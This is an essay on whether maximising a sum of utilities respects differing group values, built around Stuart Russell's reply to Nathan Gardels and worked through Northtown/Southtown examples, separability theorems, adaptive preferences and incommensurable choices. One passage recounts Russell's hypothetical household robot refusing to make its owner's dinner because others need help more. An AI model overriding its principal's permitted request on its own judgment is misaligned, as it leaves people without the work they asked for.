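# Summed utility and the conflicting values of different groups

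## The claim that a sum of utilities respects every group's values

Summed utility is a rule for making one decision on behalf of many people. The decision-maker scores how strongly each person prefers each option, adds the scores across people and chooses the option with the largest total. The rule comes from utilitarianism, the moral theory that people should bring about as much well-being as possible. Economists use the rule to rank policies, and some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to, favour it too. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) restates utilitarianism for computer scientists as maximising the expected sum of everyone's utility functions. According to *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), most attempts to combine people's values in AI use the sum or a related rule, such as majority voting.

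The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who heads the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, holds that a sum of utilities can do justice to groups who want different kinds of life. On his account, an AI system that maximised the sum would follow a group's own values whenever a choice affected only that group. Where groups conflict, the system would have to make tradeoffs, as any decision-maker would.

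### The exchange in *Noema*

Russell was answering Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief of *Noema Magazine*, who argued in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment* (26 April 2024) that human values and ideas of the good life are too diverse to fit one universal model. Gardels mainly contrasts Silicon Valley, where he finds a libertarian picture of the sovereign individual, with China, where he finds a picture of the person as part of a collective, with Confucian, Buddhist and Daoist roots. He sets an early OpenAI mission statement, which described AI as "an extension of individual human wills", beside a 2023 demand from the Cyberspace Administration of China that generated content "embody core socialist values". He also points to differences within the West, quoting Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral, who thinks that French and American values differ in small ways that matter. He concludes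 that aligning AI with universal values must above all mean "the recognition of particularity".

Russell thought this a caricature of what alignment researchers are doing, and his reply appeared in a follow-up by Gardels, *Human-Compatible AI*. The follow-up is undated, but Gardels calls his April essay "recent" in it, so the reply probably belongs to 2024 as well. Nobody Russell knows of in the field, he wrote, believes in a single universal set of values to put into the machine. He did not disagree with Gardels's conclusion about particularity. He only denied that it was hard to act on:

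- A simple utilitarian AI that maximises the sum of utilities for all humanity "necessarily implements exactly the plurality of values you describe".
- If its action affects only Chinese people, the choice will reflect their supposed communitarian values. If the action affects only Americans, the choice will reflect their supposed individualism.
- If a choice affects both, and their preferences conflict, there will have to be tradeoffs, whether the decision falls to an AI system, the United Nations, Microsoft or God.

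Russell hedged with the word "supposed", and Gardels had admitted that his sketch of the two cultures risked "reductive essentialism". The argument requires only that two groups want different things, so it does not matter whether the sketch is accurate.

Russell uses the utilitarian AI as an example to show that one system can serve many value systems at once. He does not say that anyone should build that exact machine, and he later suggests a limit on how much weight deeply held religious belief, communitarianism or individualism should receive. Still, the word "necessarily" makes his claim strong, because he is claiming that respect for plural values follows from adding up utilities, without a further rule about cultures.

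### Predicting preferences instead of installing values

The reply is based on a proposal from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which Gardels quotes at length. Readers had asked Russell whose values he meant to put into machines, and who would get to decide. He answered that the question rests on an ambiguity in the word "values". In ordinary speech, values are what a person turns to in a moral dilemma, while in economics and AI, value means roughly the same as utility, the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise". Russell means the technical sense, and would rather say "preferences" to avoid confusion.

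Russell proposes a machine that learns to predict which life each person would prefer and treats its predictions as uncertain and incomplete. He says it would be a mistake for engineers to write a value system into the machine, because getting the values exactly right is so difficult and getting them wrong could be catastrophic. In principle, the machine could hold billions of preference models, one for every person on Earth. Russell did not think this was too much to ask of future systems, given that Facebook already kept more than two billion individual profiles.

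In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell reduces the design to three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) interprets behaviour broadly, counting choices, inaction, commands, requests, permissions, artifacts and social structures as evidence.

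A toy case from Russell's slides, hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), illustrates how a robot might learn what a person values. The person values staples slightly more than paperclips, at 51 cents a staple and 49 cents a clip. The robot doesn't know this and starts by treating every possible division of value between the two goods as equally likely. The person first picks two staples, two clips or one of each. The robot watches, then produces 90 staples, 90 clips or 50 of each. Two staples are the best first pick considered alone, worth $1.02, but the robot would infer a marked preference for staples and produce 90 more, for a total of $46.92. One of each is worth only $1.00, but the robot would infer that the person values the two goods about equally and produce 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. The person therefore does best by giving up two cents to show how weak the preference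 is. A robot that knew only which good the person preferred would have done worse, and a sum of utilities needs the strength of preferences as input.

People make mistakes, so their behaviour doesn't always reflect their preferences. A machine that took every chess move as a deliberate expression of preference would conclude that the loser had wanted to lose. Russell therefore says that the machine must take account of how people think and decide. In *If We Succeed*, he also lists open research problems, including how a machine should decide when its actions affect several people, what to do about the preferences of evil individuals, how to treat goods that people want because others lack them, and how to compare one person's preferences with another's.

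The proposal contains a method for finding out what each person prefers and a rule for combining the results, and the two are easy to confuse. A machine with a perfect model of every living person's preferences would still need a rule for what to do when two people disagree. Summing utilities provides that rule, which needs to be stated more exactly.

### Utility and the sum

Take two invented towns. Northtown has 900 people, who prize shared facilities. Southtown has 100 people, who prize private choice.

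A person's utility for an outcome is a number showing how strongly that person prefers it. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli proposed measuring value by an internal quantity, which he called utility, instead of by money. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. One axiom is that anybody who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

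The utilities come from choices among gambles. Suppose a Northtown resident likes a public swimming pool best, a public library next, and a division of the land into private plots least. If we set her utility for the pool at 1 and for the plots at 0, we can find her utility for the library by offering her either the library for certain or a lottery with some chance of the pool and otherwise the plots. If she is indifferent when the chance of the pool is 70 per cent, her utility for the library is 0.7.

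Her choices don't determine the zero point or the unit of her utility scale. The numbers 100, 70 and 0 describe her choices just as well as 1, 0.7 and 0, and so do 15, 12 and 5. For this reason, *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* tested whether models ranked scenarios correctly by pleasantness, not whether they matched particular scores.

The summed utility of an option *a* is then

W(a) = Σ w_i u_i(a)

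where u_i(a) is the utility of option *a* for person *i*, w_i is the weight by which the decider multiplies that person's utility before adding, and Σ means that the addition runs over everyone. The weights are equal unless stated otherwise. When an option could turn out in several ways, u_i(a) is the person's expected utility: each possible outcome contributes its utility times its probability.

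A choice affects a person if their utility differs between the options. In a one-group choice, everybody outside one group is indifferent between the options.

Suppose a vacant lot in Northtown could become a pool or private plots. Each of the 900 Northtowners has a utility of 1 for the pool and 0 for the plots, while each of the 100 Southtowners has a utility of 0.5 for either. With every weight set to 1, the pool scores 900 + 50 = 950 and the plots score 0 + 50 = 50. Now suppose a similar lot is available in Southtown. Each Southtowner has a utility of 1 for plots and 0 for a pool, and each Northtowner has a utility of 0.5 for either. The plots score 100 + 450 = 550 and the pool scores 0 + 450 = 450. Under the same formula, Northtown gets a pool and Southtown gets plots, even though Northtown has nine times as many people, which illustrates Russell's point about Chinese and American values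 on a small scale.

Now suppose the two towns share a grant that can pay for either one large pool or vouchers that households spend as they like. Northtowners want the pool and Southtowners want the vouchers. Whichever option wins, one town gets less than it could have had, and that would still be true if a mayor or a referendum made the choice instead of the AI system.

Economists have a principle for easy cases, the Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking should too. It gives no guidance on the grant, since the towns disagree. A decider needs some rule for trading one person's utility against another's, and the sum has rivals:

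- Maximin picks the option whose worst-off person is best off.
- Leximin works like maximin, and breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off person.
- The Nash product multiplies utilities, measured from a fixed baseline, instead of adding them.

These rules can rank plans differently even with two people. Suppose a Northtowner and a Southtowner have utilities of 9 and 1 under one plan, and 5 and 4 under another, with the baseline at zero. The sum ranks the first plan higher, by 10 to 9. Maximin and leximin rank the second higher because its worse-off person has 4 rather than 1, and so does the Nash product, by 20 to 9. Both people maximise their own utility and have definite preferences, so the difference in rankings comes entirely from the choice of rule.

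### What the argument needs

Russell's argument has two steps. First, when a choice affects only one group, everyone else's utilities add the same amount to each option's total, so the group's own utilities determine which option has the highest total. Second, when groups affected by a choice want opposite things, someone must lose something, and summing utilities is one way to decide who loses and how much. The conclusion that a summing AI respects the plurality of human values follows from these steps only if six conditions hold.

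1. The utilities of a group's members capture the group's values. Russell's machine has a model of each person and no separate model of a people, a faith or a town. Communitarian values can reach the total only as the preferences of individual communitarians. This presupposes that each person has a utility function in the first place. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that even one person's preferences may be incomplete, because some options resist comparison.

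2. Outsiders are indifferent. The Northtown lot is a one-group choice only if no Southtowner's utility differs between the pool and the plots, for any reason whatever. Living at a distance, or having no legal stake in the lot, is not enough.

3. Utilities share a scale. Since each person's choices leave the unit of their utility open, adding a Northtowner's number to a Southtowner's requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgment that one person's gain in utility is larger or smaller than another's. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* observes, the usual justifications for aggregating preferences assume that such comparisons are possible.

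4. The sum is an acceptable way to trade one group's losses against another's gains. That everyone faces tradeoffs does not yet show which tradeoffs to make, and maximin, leximin and the Nash product would all make some of them differently. *Positive Alignment* (2026) holds that when values are in fundamental opposition, the design of an AI system becomes a normative choice and is no longer simple optimisation.

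5. People share beliefs about the facts. Expected utilities depend on probabilities as well as on tastes. If Northtowners expect the pool to last fifty years and Southtowners expect it to crack in five, the machine has to use somebody's forecast. Russell's slides attach a condition of this sort to a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, on which a policy that satisfies the Pareto principle maximises a weighted sum: the people concerned must have a common prior, meaning the same starting probabilities for what the future holds.

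6. A real system can maximise such a sum. It would have to estimate the utilities of everyone a choice affects, from behaviour that is full of mistakes, and then search the available options for the one with the highest total. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* treats the computational intractability of this task as a difficulty in its own right, separate from the theoretical problems of comparing and adding preferences.

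## Choices that affect only one group

Russell's claim about choices that affect only Chinese people, or only Americans, comes down to algebra, and the algebra works.

### The proof

Let G be a group, and let *a* and *b* be two options between which everyone outside G is indifferent. The difference between the two summed utilities splits into a part for G's members (written *i*) and a part for the outsiders (written *j*):

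W(a) − W(b) = Σ w_i [u_i(a) − u_i(b)] + Σ w_j [u_j(a) − u_j(b)]

A person who is indifferent between two options has the same utility for both. If everyone outside G is indifferent, the difference between the options' total utilities comes entirely from G, so option *a* has the larger total for the whole population exactly when it has the larger total for G. If the outsiders are indifferent among all the available options, this holds for every pair of options, so any option that maximises the whole population's total also maximises G's.

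The proof does not depend on how many outsiders there are, how well off they are or what weights the decider gives them. It also does not require comparing an insider's utility with an outsider's. The decider still has to compare the utilities of G's members with each other, unless they all agree.

Suppose Southtown must choose between a private boiler in every house and one shared heating plant. Eighty of its 100 people have a utility of 1 for boilers and 0 for the plant, and the other 20 have the reverse. Each of the 900 Northtowners has a utility of 0.5 either way. Boilers score 80 + 450 = 530 and the plant scores 20 + 450 = 470. If Northtowners were better off, at 0.9 each, the totals would be 890 and 830. If each Northtowner at 0.5 had a weight of ten, they would be 4,580 and 4,520. The gap is always 60, which is the gap within Southtown. (The 20 who wanted the plant lose, and whether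 that counts as respecting Southtown's values is a separate matter.)

### Separability

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, define the relevant property, separability, by comparing two situations. Some people have the same utilities in both. Everyone else is indifferent among all the options in each situation, though perhaps better off in one than in the other. A separable rule ranks the options the same way in both situations. They take the name "unconcerned individuals" for the indifferent people from Amartya Sen, and they think it unreasonable to let those people's level of welfare influence the choice. The economist Eric Maskin calls the same axiom "elimination of indifferent individuals".

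A decider with a separable rule can make choices with limited information. In their later survey, *Social Welfare Functionals and Interpersonal Comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2001) point out that the decider need not settle exactly who belongs to the population, as long as it includes everybody with an interest in the matter. Marcus Fleming, who stated a version of the principle in 1952, valued it for a similar reason. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, his examples of people whose situation we can safely ignore were present-day Martians and Earthlings of the far future. Russell's machine would also benefit. To choose Southtown's heating, it would need models of only 100 people, plus good grounds for believing that the other 900 don't care.

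When a group is unanimous, a principle weaker than separability is enough. The strong Pareto principle ranks one option above another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. If every Southtowner wants boilers and no Northtowner minds, strong Pareto selects boilers. Separability adds something only when the members of the group disagree. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, John Harsanyi took the Pareto principle to make moral evaluation depend only on the people affected when they agree, and separability to do the same when they don't. Russell's illustration gives each nation a single set of values, so strong Pareto is enough for the case as he states it. Separability is needed for real nations, because their members disagree.

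### Rules that depend on the outsiders

Some well-known rules, such as maximin, are not separable. Suppose two Southtowners would each have a utility of 5 under one heating scheme and 9 under another, while a Northtowner would have a utility of 1 under either. Maximin ranks the schemes as equal because the lowest utility is 1 in both cases, even though both Southtowners prefer the second. Leximin ranks the second scheme higher because, after the tie at 1, it compares the utility of the next worst-off person, which is 9 under the second scheme and 5 under the first.

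Rank-weighted rules fail less obviously. Such a rule sorts people from worst off to best off and gives the lower ranks larger weights, say 3, 2 and 1 for three people. Two insiders face an equal plan, which puts both of them at 4, and an unequal plan, which puts one at 2 and the other at 7.5. With an indifferent outsider at 0, the equal plan wins:

- equal plan: (3 × 0) + (2 × 4) + (1 × 4) = 12
- unequal plan: (3 × 0) + (2 × 2) + (1 × 7.5) = 11.5

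With the outsider at 10, it loses:

- equal plan: (3 × 4) + (2 × 4) + (1 × 10) = 30
- unequal plan: (3 × 2) + (2 × 7.5) + (1 × 10) = 31

The outsider changes the result by occupying a rank. If the outsider is worst off, they have a weight of 3 and the insiders have 2 and 1, so the worse-off insider counts twice as much as the better-off one. If the outsider is best off, they have a weight of 1 and the insiders have 3 and 2, so the worse-off insider counts only one and a half times as much.

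Other rules give these results for the same two plans:

| Rule | Outsider at 0 | Outsider at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Unequal plan, 9.5 to 8 | Unequal plan, 19.5 to 18 |
| Leximin | Equal plan | Equal plan |
| Maximin | Tie, 0 to 0 | Equal plan, 4 to 2 |
| Rank-weighted (3, 2, 1) | Equal plan, 12 to 11.5 | Unequal plan, 31 to 30 |
| Nash product | Tie, 0 to 0 | Equal plan, 160 to 150 |

The Nash product is separable as long as every utility is positive. An outsider's positive utility multiplies both plans' products by the same number, so their order doesn't change, but a utility of 0 makes both products 0. In their survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers use the fact that ranking by the product is the same as ranking by the sum of the utilities' logarithms. The baseline from which utilities are measured also has to stay fixed, because the outsider's level would matter again if the decider measured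 everyone from the average utility of the whole population.

An egalitarian can reply that unaffected people's levels ought to matter. *Old and new joint characterizations of leximin and variants of rank-weighted utilitarianism* (Sakamoto 2024) gives a case with four people. Two of them would be at 10 and 20 under one option and at 8 and 30 under another, while the other two stay at 90 and 100. Someone who dislikes inequality may choose the first option, because the second pushes the poorest person further behind. If the two unaffected people are at 1 and 0 instead, the person who would drop to 8 is no longer among the worst off, and the other person's gain of 10 looks more attractive. A separable rule has to choose the same option in both cases, but a rule that gives the worst-off person a weight of 0.7 and everybody else 0.1 picks the first option in the rich society, by 28 to 27.6, and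 the second in the poor one, by 3.9 to 3.1.

I'm inclined to think the egalitarian has a point about inequality, because how bad a loss is may depend on where it leaves a person relative to others.

This is a serious drawback for Russell's purpose, though, because whether a divided Southtown got its boilers could depend on how well Northtown was doing, even if nobody in Northtown had any preference about boilers. Sakamoto proposes a weaker axiom, rank separability, which lets the decider ignore unaffected people only when both their utilities and their ranks stay the same. Rank-weighted rules satisfy this axiom. With positive weights they also satisfy strong Pareto, so even this egalitarian would let a unanimous Southtown have its boilers.

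### How far separability leads towards the sum

Anyone who finds the Southtown result obviously right accepts one of the main premises in the proofs that single out summing. Fleming gave the first such proof, and Harsanyi endorsed it in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the idea with Ann, who likes apples; Bob, who likes bananas; and Cat, who likes coconuts.

1. Choose a small amount of apple for Ann as a measuring unit.
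2. Divide Bob's bananas into increments, each of which does exactly as much good as giving Ann that first unit. Divide Cat's coconuts in the same way, and use Bob's first increment to measure out the rest of Ann's apples.
3. By separability, the rate of exchange between any two people does not depend on what the third one has. An increment can therefore move from Bob to Cat, or from Cat to Ann, without making the whole distribution better or worse.
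4. Convert each distribution into an equally good one in which Ann has everything, and count her increments. The better distribution is the one with more.

Counting increments is the same as adding utilities if a person's utility is the number of increments they hold. The proof also requires at least three people, a complete and consistent ranking, and continuity, which means that tiny changes in people's situations never change the ranking abruptly. The increments are steps of equal moral value, which may not be equal steps of well-being. If a given gain in well-being matters more when the person is worse off, the result is prioritarianism rather than utilitarianism.

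In *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, Maskin adds the premises that get from this general form to the plain sum. He starts with strong Pareto, continuity and independence, which requires the ranking of any set of options to depend only on people's utilities for those options. Together these three premises imply that the decider maximises some continuous function of everyone's utilities. Separability turns the function into a sum in which each person's utility may first be transformed in a different way. Anonymity, which requires the decider to ignore who has which utility, makes the transformation the same for everyone. Full comparability requires the ranking to stay the same if everyone's utilities are multiplied by the same positive number and shifted by the same amount, which makes the transformation a straight line.

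The last axiom is easy to doubt. Maskin mentions Sen's suggestion that there may be a level of utility below which misery dominates, and a rule with such a threshold can change its ranking when the same amount is added to everyone's utility. So can the Nash product, which multiplies utilities together. It ranks utilities of 3 and 4 above utilities of 1 and 10, by 12 to 10, but if everyone's utility rises by 10, it ranks the second pair higher, by 220 to 182.

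The axiomatic case for leximin is close to the case for the sum. In their 1977 paper, d'Aspremont and Gevers derive both rules from independence, strong Pareto and anonymity, together with different assumptions about interpersonal comparison. If the decider can compare people's gains but not their levels, the rule must be the sum. Separability follows from these assumptions. Since each person's zero point is arbitrary, moving an indifferent person from 2 to 200 only relabels that person's scale and cannot change the ranking. If the decider can compare levels but not gains, separability has to be assumed as a separate premise. With that premise and a small equity condition, the rule must be leximin. The equity condition excludes leximax, the mirror image of leximin that favours the best off.

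In 1978 Deschamps and Gevers considered a decider who can compare both levels and gains of utility. As Sakamoto restates their theorem, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and full comparability allow only three kinds of rule when there are three or more people: leximin, leximax and weak utilitarianism. Weak utilitarianism follows the sum whenever the sums differ and may break ties in any way. In Sakamoto's proof, separability forces the trade-off between a worse-off person's utility and a better-off person's to be the same at every rank. Either the worse-off person always takes priority, the better-off person always does, or their gains count equally. This excludes mixed rules, such as leximin for the worst-off few and a sum for the rest.

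Continuity then eliminates leximin and leximax. Leximin ranks utilities of 1 and 100 above 1 and 1, but the ranking reverses if the first person's utility in the first pair drops by any amount, even to 0.999. A person who thinks that no gain to the rich can justify any loss to the poorest will not regard that jump as a defect. So Russell's result for one-group choices supports separable rules in general, and choosing the sum over leximin requires a further argument.

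These theorems also derive conclusions about hard cases from assumptions about easy ones. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, assumed that a decider chooses equitably, in a given sense, whenever all but two people are indifferent. Given independence and no restriction on people's utilities, he showed that the decider's choices must be equitable in the same sense however many people are in conflict. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, also start from two-person conflicts, because they think people can judge these with more confidence than disputes among many. They require the decider to be indifferent when two people's opposed preferences are equally strong and nobody else cares. Combined with Harsanyi's axioms for gambles, this requirement implies that the decider ranks options by the sum of people's utilities, each rescaled to run from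 0 to 1.

### Why few choices affect only one group

Everything so far assumes that outsiders are exactly indifferent, but even a slight preference can matter when there are many of them. Suppose smoke from Southtown's boilers drifts north and lowers each Northtowner's utility from 0.5 to 0.43. Boilers now score 80 + 387 = 467, against 470 for the plant. The 900 Northtowners lose 0.07 each, a total of 63, which exceeds the 60 that Southtown gains from having boilers instead of the plant.

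A choice can affect another group without any physical spillover. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that both Fleming and Harsanyi counted a person as affected even if their own income stayed the same, as long as their well-being depended on how that income compared with other people's. If cheap boilers made Southtowners richer and Northtowners minded being poorer by comparison, the choice of heating would affect both groups. The same would be true if Northtowners simply disapproved of how Southtowners live.

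Russell has used household robots to show how a private request can affect strangers. Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won’t feed you the cat)* describes his hypothetical robots that delay plane flights to help with their owner's dinner plans, or that abandon the family to help poor people in Sudan. In his talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, an owner asks the robot for dinner after a hard day's work. The robot answers that other people are "in more urgent need than you", so the owner has to cook.

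The delayed flights are an ordinary spillover. The abandoned family illustrates opportunity cost, the value of the best thing a person or machine could have done instead. If the robot's only options are making pasta or soup, the choice of dinner affects only the household. But if it could spend the hour helping someone else, that person's utility also depends on the choice, so they are affected under the definition used here.

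The same thing happens with Southtown's heating, even without smoke. Suppose a machine has produced an adequate boiler scheme, worth 80 to Southtown, and two more hours of design would raise this to 85. It could instead spend those hours on the appointment system at Northtown's clinic, which would raise each Northtowner's utility by 0.01, for a total of 9. A summing machine would work on the appointment system, because a gain of 9 is larger than a gain of 5. A shared budget has the same effect, since money spent on better boilers can't go to Northtown's library.

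Separability still helps when groups share a resource. Suppose the towns share ten hours of the machine's time. However the hours are divided, the machine does best by using each town's share to maximize that town's summed utility, provided that neither use affects the other town. The towns conflict only over how to divide the hours. Russell contrasts choices that affect one group with choices that affect both, but a single decision often includes both kinds, since it settles how to split a resource and how to use each group's share.

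Precedent can also link choices that look separate. If the machine has to treat similar requests alike, approving Southtown's boilers commits it to approving the next town's, so the choice is between general rules that affect both towns. A language model trained on pooled judgments from many groups may have a related problem, because training it on one group's answers can change the answers it gives another.

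### Having a stake and having a say

Whether a choice affects only one group depends on whose utilities it changes, not on who has the authority to decide. Southtown's council may have sole legal power over heating even though smoke from the town's heating drifts north. Conversely, a joint referendum could give Northtowners a vote on Southtown's street lamps, which they never see and don't care about.

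The theorems about separability concern only the first claim. In 1977, d'Aspremont and Gevers said that their planner makes "social welfare judgements" rather than committee decisions. Their later survey distinguishes the two because people can misrepresent their preferences in a political decision, and because procedures such as voting rules matter in their own right. A person can consistently approve of a voting procedure and object on moral grounds to a law it produced.

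When a choice affects only Southtown, the sum follows Southtown's preferences, but a vote may not. Suppose that in the referendum on street lamps, Southtowners split 60 to 40, with equally strong preferences on each side, and the 900 indifferent Northtowners toss coins instead of abstaining. The sum favors the Southtown majority because the Northtowners add nothing to it. In the referendum, however, the Northtowners' votes would overturn the majority's 20-vote lead about one time in four.

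Legal authority can protect a group when summed utility does not. Russell's sentence in the reply that Gardels published is about an action that "affects only Chinese people", and it gives no group a right to decide anything. Some people who want AI to respect different cultures may have self-government in mind, which would let a town keep control of its heating even if the neighbours were slightly worse off. A machine that sums utility does not guarantee that control. If the smoke lowers each Northtowner's utility by 0.06, Southtown keeps its boilers, but if it lowers it by 0.07, Southtown gets the plant, regardless of any rules about heating in its charter.

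## Whether members' utilities capture a group's values

Summed utility follows Southtowners' preferences when a choice affects only them. Russell says that such a choice will also reflect the group's values, but the proof can't support that claim because it takes people's utilities as given. Residents' utilities might leave out much of what their town values, or include things that nobody there would call a value.

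### Three meanings of "a group's values"

A group's values might be what its members prefer, what its institutions or traditions prescribe, or what its members would endorse on reflection. When Gardels writes about China, he moves between old traditions such as Confucianism and the rules of a government regulator. He recalls that when he asked the AI entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee whether censorship would distort Chinese language models, Lee answered that cultural zones with different values will censor different things. But a censor's rules may not match what the people subject to them want. Russell's reply is about Chinese people's preferences, so his machine would follow the regulator only as far as those people wanted it to.

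Suppose Southtown has to decide how to deal with fires, and nobody in Northtown cares what it chooses. Residents can go without a fire service and keep their money, every household can buy a contract from a private fire company of its choice, or the town can run a shared brigade. Fires are rare, so most residents would rather keep their money. The town's charter, written by people who distrusted shared services, requires private contracts. If residents thought it over, they would see that a fire in one unprotected house can spread down the whole street, and they would favour the brigade.

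| Option | Southtown's total utility now | Charter | Total utility after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No service | 70 | Forbids it | 20 |
| Private contracts | 50 | Requires it | 60 |
| Shared brigade | 40 | Forbids it | 80 |

A machine that sums present utilities chooses no service, and one that sums reflective utilities chooses the brigade. Neither follows the charter.

The charter can affect the sum only through the utilities of people who care about it. If loyalty to the charter added 0.25 to each resident's present utility for private contracts, that option's total would rise from 50 to 75 and it would win. Russell's defenders can say this is right, because a rule that no living member cares about can hardly be one of the town's values. Traditionalists won't accept this, because they think a tradition binds even members who want to abandon it. The sum can include the strength of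 that belief, but it doesn't treat the tradition as binding.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (the ones their behaviour shows), informed preferences, interests or values. By values he means what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Philosophers dispute whether objective values exist, so he argues that in practice a system can only align with somebody's beliefs about value. This doesn't solve Southtown's problem, because the people who wrote the charter and the present residents have different beliefs.

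### Dissent within a group

As Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, points out, people disagree about values within cultures as well as across them. Suppose Southtown's only school can teach in the national language or in the old regional one, and Northtowners are again indifferent. The result depends on how many people are on each side and how much they care:

- If 70 people have a utility of 1 for the national language and 0 for the old one, and the other 30 have the reverse, the national language wins by 70 to 30. The minority gets nothing.
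- If the 70 care less, with 0.6 for the national language and 0.3 for the old one, while the 30 have 0 and 0.9, the old language wins by 48 to 42. The minority prevails because its preference is stronger.
- If the split is 55 to 45, with utilities of 1 and 0, and everybody has a utility of 0.6 for teaching half the lessons in each language, the compromise wins with 60, against 55 and 45.

In the last case, 55 people may think the town's values call for lessons in the national language, and 45 may think they call for lessons in the old one. Nobody thinks half-and-half lessons express Southtown's values. The compromise could still be the best decision available, but describing it as carrying out the town's values would be misleading.

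Russell has a good answer, which is that a divided group has no single set of values, so every rule for deciding on its behalf will disappoint somebody. A machine with a model of each person at least gives dissenters some influence, which a council speaking in the name of tradition might not. The formula also doesn't depend on where one group ends and another begins. If the school had two classrooms, and the language of one made no difference to families in the other, separability would let each set of families have the language it wanted. Summing can therefore respect plural values on a much smaller scale than nations.

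Describing a group's values by its members' utilities leaves out the reasons behind a disagreement. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two groups who rank free speech and content moderation in opposite orders. One group may value free speech because it helps people find the truth, while the other wants limits on harmful speech because it threatens people's dignity. They can answer each other's arguments and perhaps change each other's minds. A pair of rankings includes none of this, so the dispute looks like a difference in taste. Similarly, when only preferences are recorded, a society that turns against slavery appears to have changed them arbitrarily rather than made progress.

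### Preferences adapted to deprivation

People who have been badly treated may ask for little. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen wrote that a person who has had a life of misfortune "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than people raised in better circumstances. Gabriel, who quotes the passage, adds that such people may wrongly believe they have no right to hope for more. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, cites Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum for the general claim that preferences adapt to what is available.

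Adaptation can distort a sum of utilities even when the sum is calculated correctly. Suppose 20 Southtowners are tenants whose families the town has always kept out of its school. A bequest can pay either for schooling for the tenants or for patios for the 80 householders. Each householder would gain 0.1 from a patio, for a total of 8. The tenants have never expected an education and would gain only 0.1 each from one, for a total of 2, so patios produce the larger sum. Had the tenants grown up with the householders' opportunities, each might have gained 0.8 from schooling, for a total of 16, and schooling would have produced the larger sum. The tenants lose out because they have learned not to want an education, and since they don't complain, an outsider might conclude that the whole town endorses the arrangement.

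Russell's slides for the Future of Life Institute list "plastic/adaptive preferences" among the difficulties, and in *If We Succeed* he notes that culture and propaganda already mould people's preferences so that they comply with those in power. He worries that a machine might also gradually change what people want into something easier to provide. He leaves open whether the machine should help a person as they are in 2022, as they will be in 2035, or some average of the two. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) extends the worry to ordinary use: if interacting with a system helps form people's preferences, a high score for satisfying those preferences can't show whether the system respected its users or reshaped them.

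One reply is to use informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they had the relevant facts and reasoned well. This helps if the tenants don't know what school is like, but less if they know and have accepted going without it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* contrasts learning, which leaves a person better informed, with adaptation to an oppressive or addictive environment, which does not make the new preferences more rational than the old in any sense. Correcting adapted preferences therefore requires a standard other than the preferences themselves. As Edelman and colleagues argue, economists who discard choices made under conditions such as addiction must first decide which conditions to discard, and they can't determine that from a list of preferences.

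Sen and Nussbaum look instead at capabilities, the things a person is able to do and be. A capability standard would count the tenants' lack of schooling as a loss whether or not they minded it, and Gabriel reports that such measures have won some agreement across cultures. But a machine that used one would need a list of important capabilities in advance, and Russell wanted to avoid installing values that way. The standard also risks condescension, because a contented member of a strict religious community may have adapted to a narrow life or may have knowingly chosen it, and her behaviour could be the same either way. Still, the tenants' case seems to me clear enough to justify a correction, because their exclusion explains both why they lack schooling and why they don't ask for it.

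### Values that resist a common scale

Gardels ended his essay by calling cultural sensibilities "incommensurate", but he didn't define the word. He might mean that nobody can measure one culture's gains against another's. In that case, Russell's result for one-group choices still holds, since it never requires comparing an insider with an outsider. But it may also be impossible to measure even one person's values on a single scale. That would be a more serious problem, because the machine would then lack the individual utilities it is supposed to add.

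The philosopher John Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, illustrates this with the choice of an occupation. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery, but that person may still have a limited set of good professions to choose from, none worse than the others. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives a harder case, in which someone must choose between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security without political freedom.

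Being unable to rank two options differs from being indifferent between them, as a small improvement to one option shows. Suppose a Southtowner can't rank staying on her family's land against moving near her grandchildren. If she were indifferent, an extra $100 for staying would make her prefer to stay. But she still can't rank the two, even though she prefers staying with the $100 to staying without it. No utility function can represent her preferences, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal. If staying and moving had equal utilities, staying with the $100 would have more utility than moving, so she would prefer it. If their utilities differed, she would already prefer one of them.

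The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that many hard choices have this structure and that their options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Someone who faces such options can commit to one of them, and her commitment can give her a reason that she didn't have before. A machine that assigned a number to each option and picked the one with the larger number would take that decision away from her. Tasioulas also sees a reason to leave such choices to people, because they form their tastes and characters by making them.

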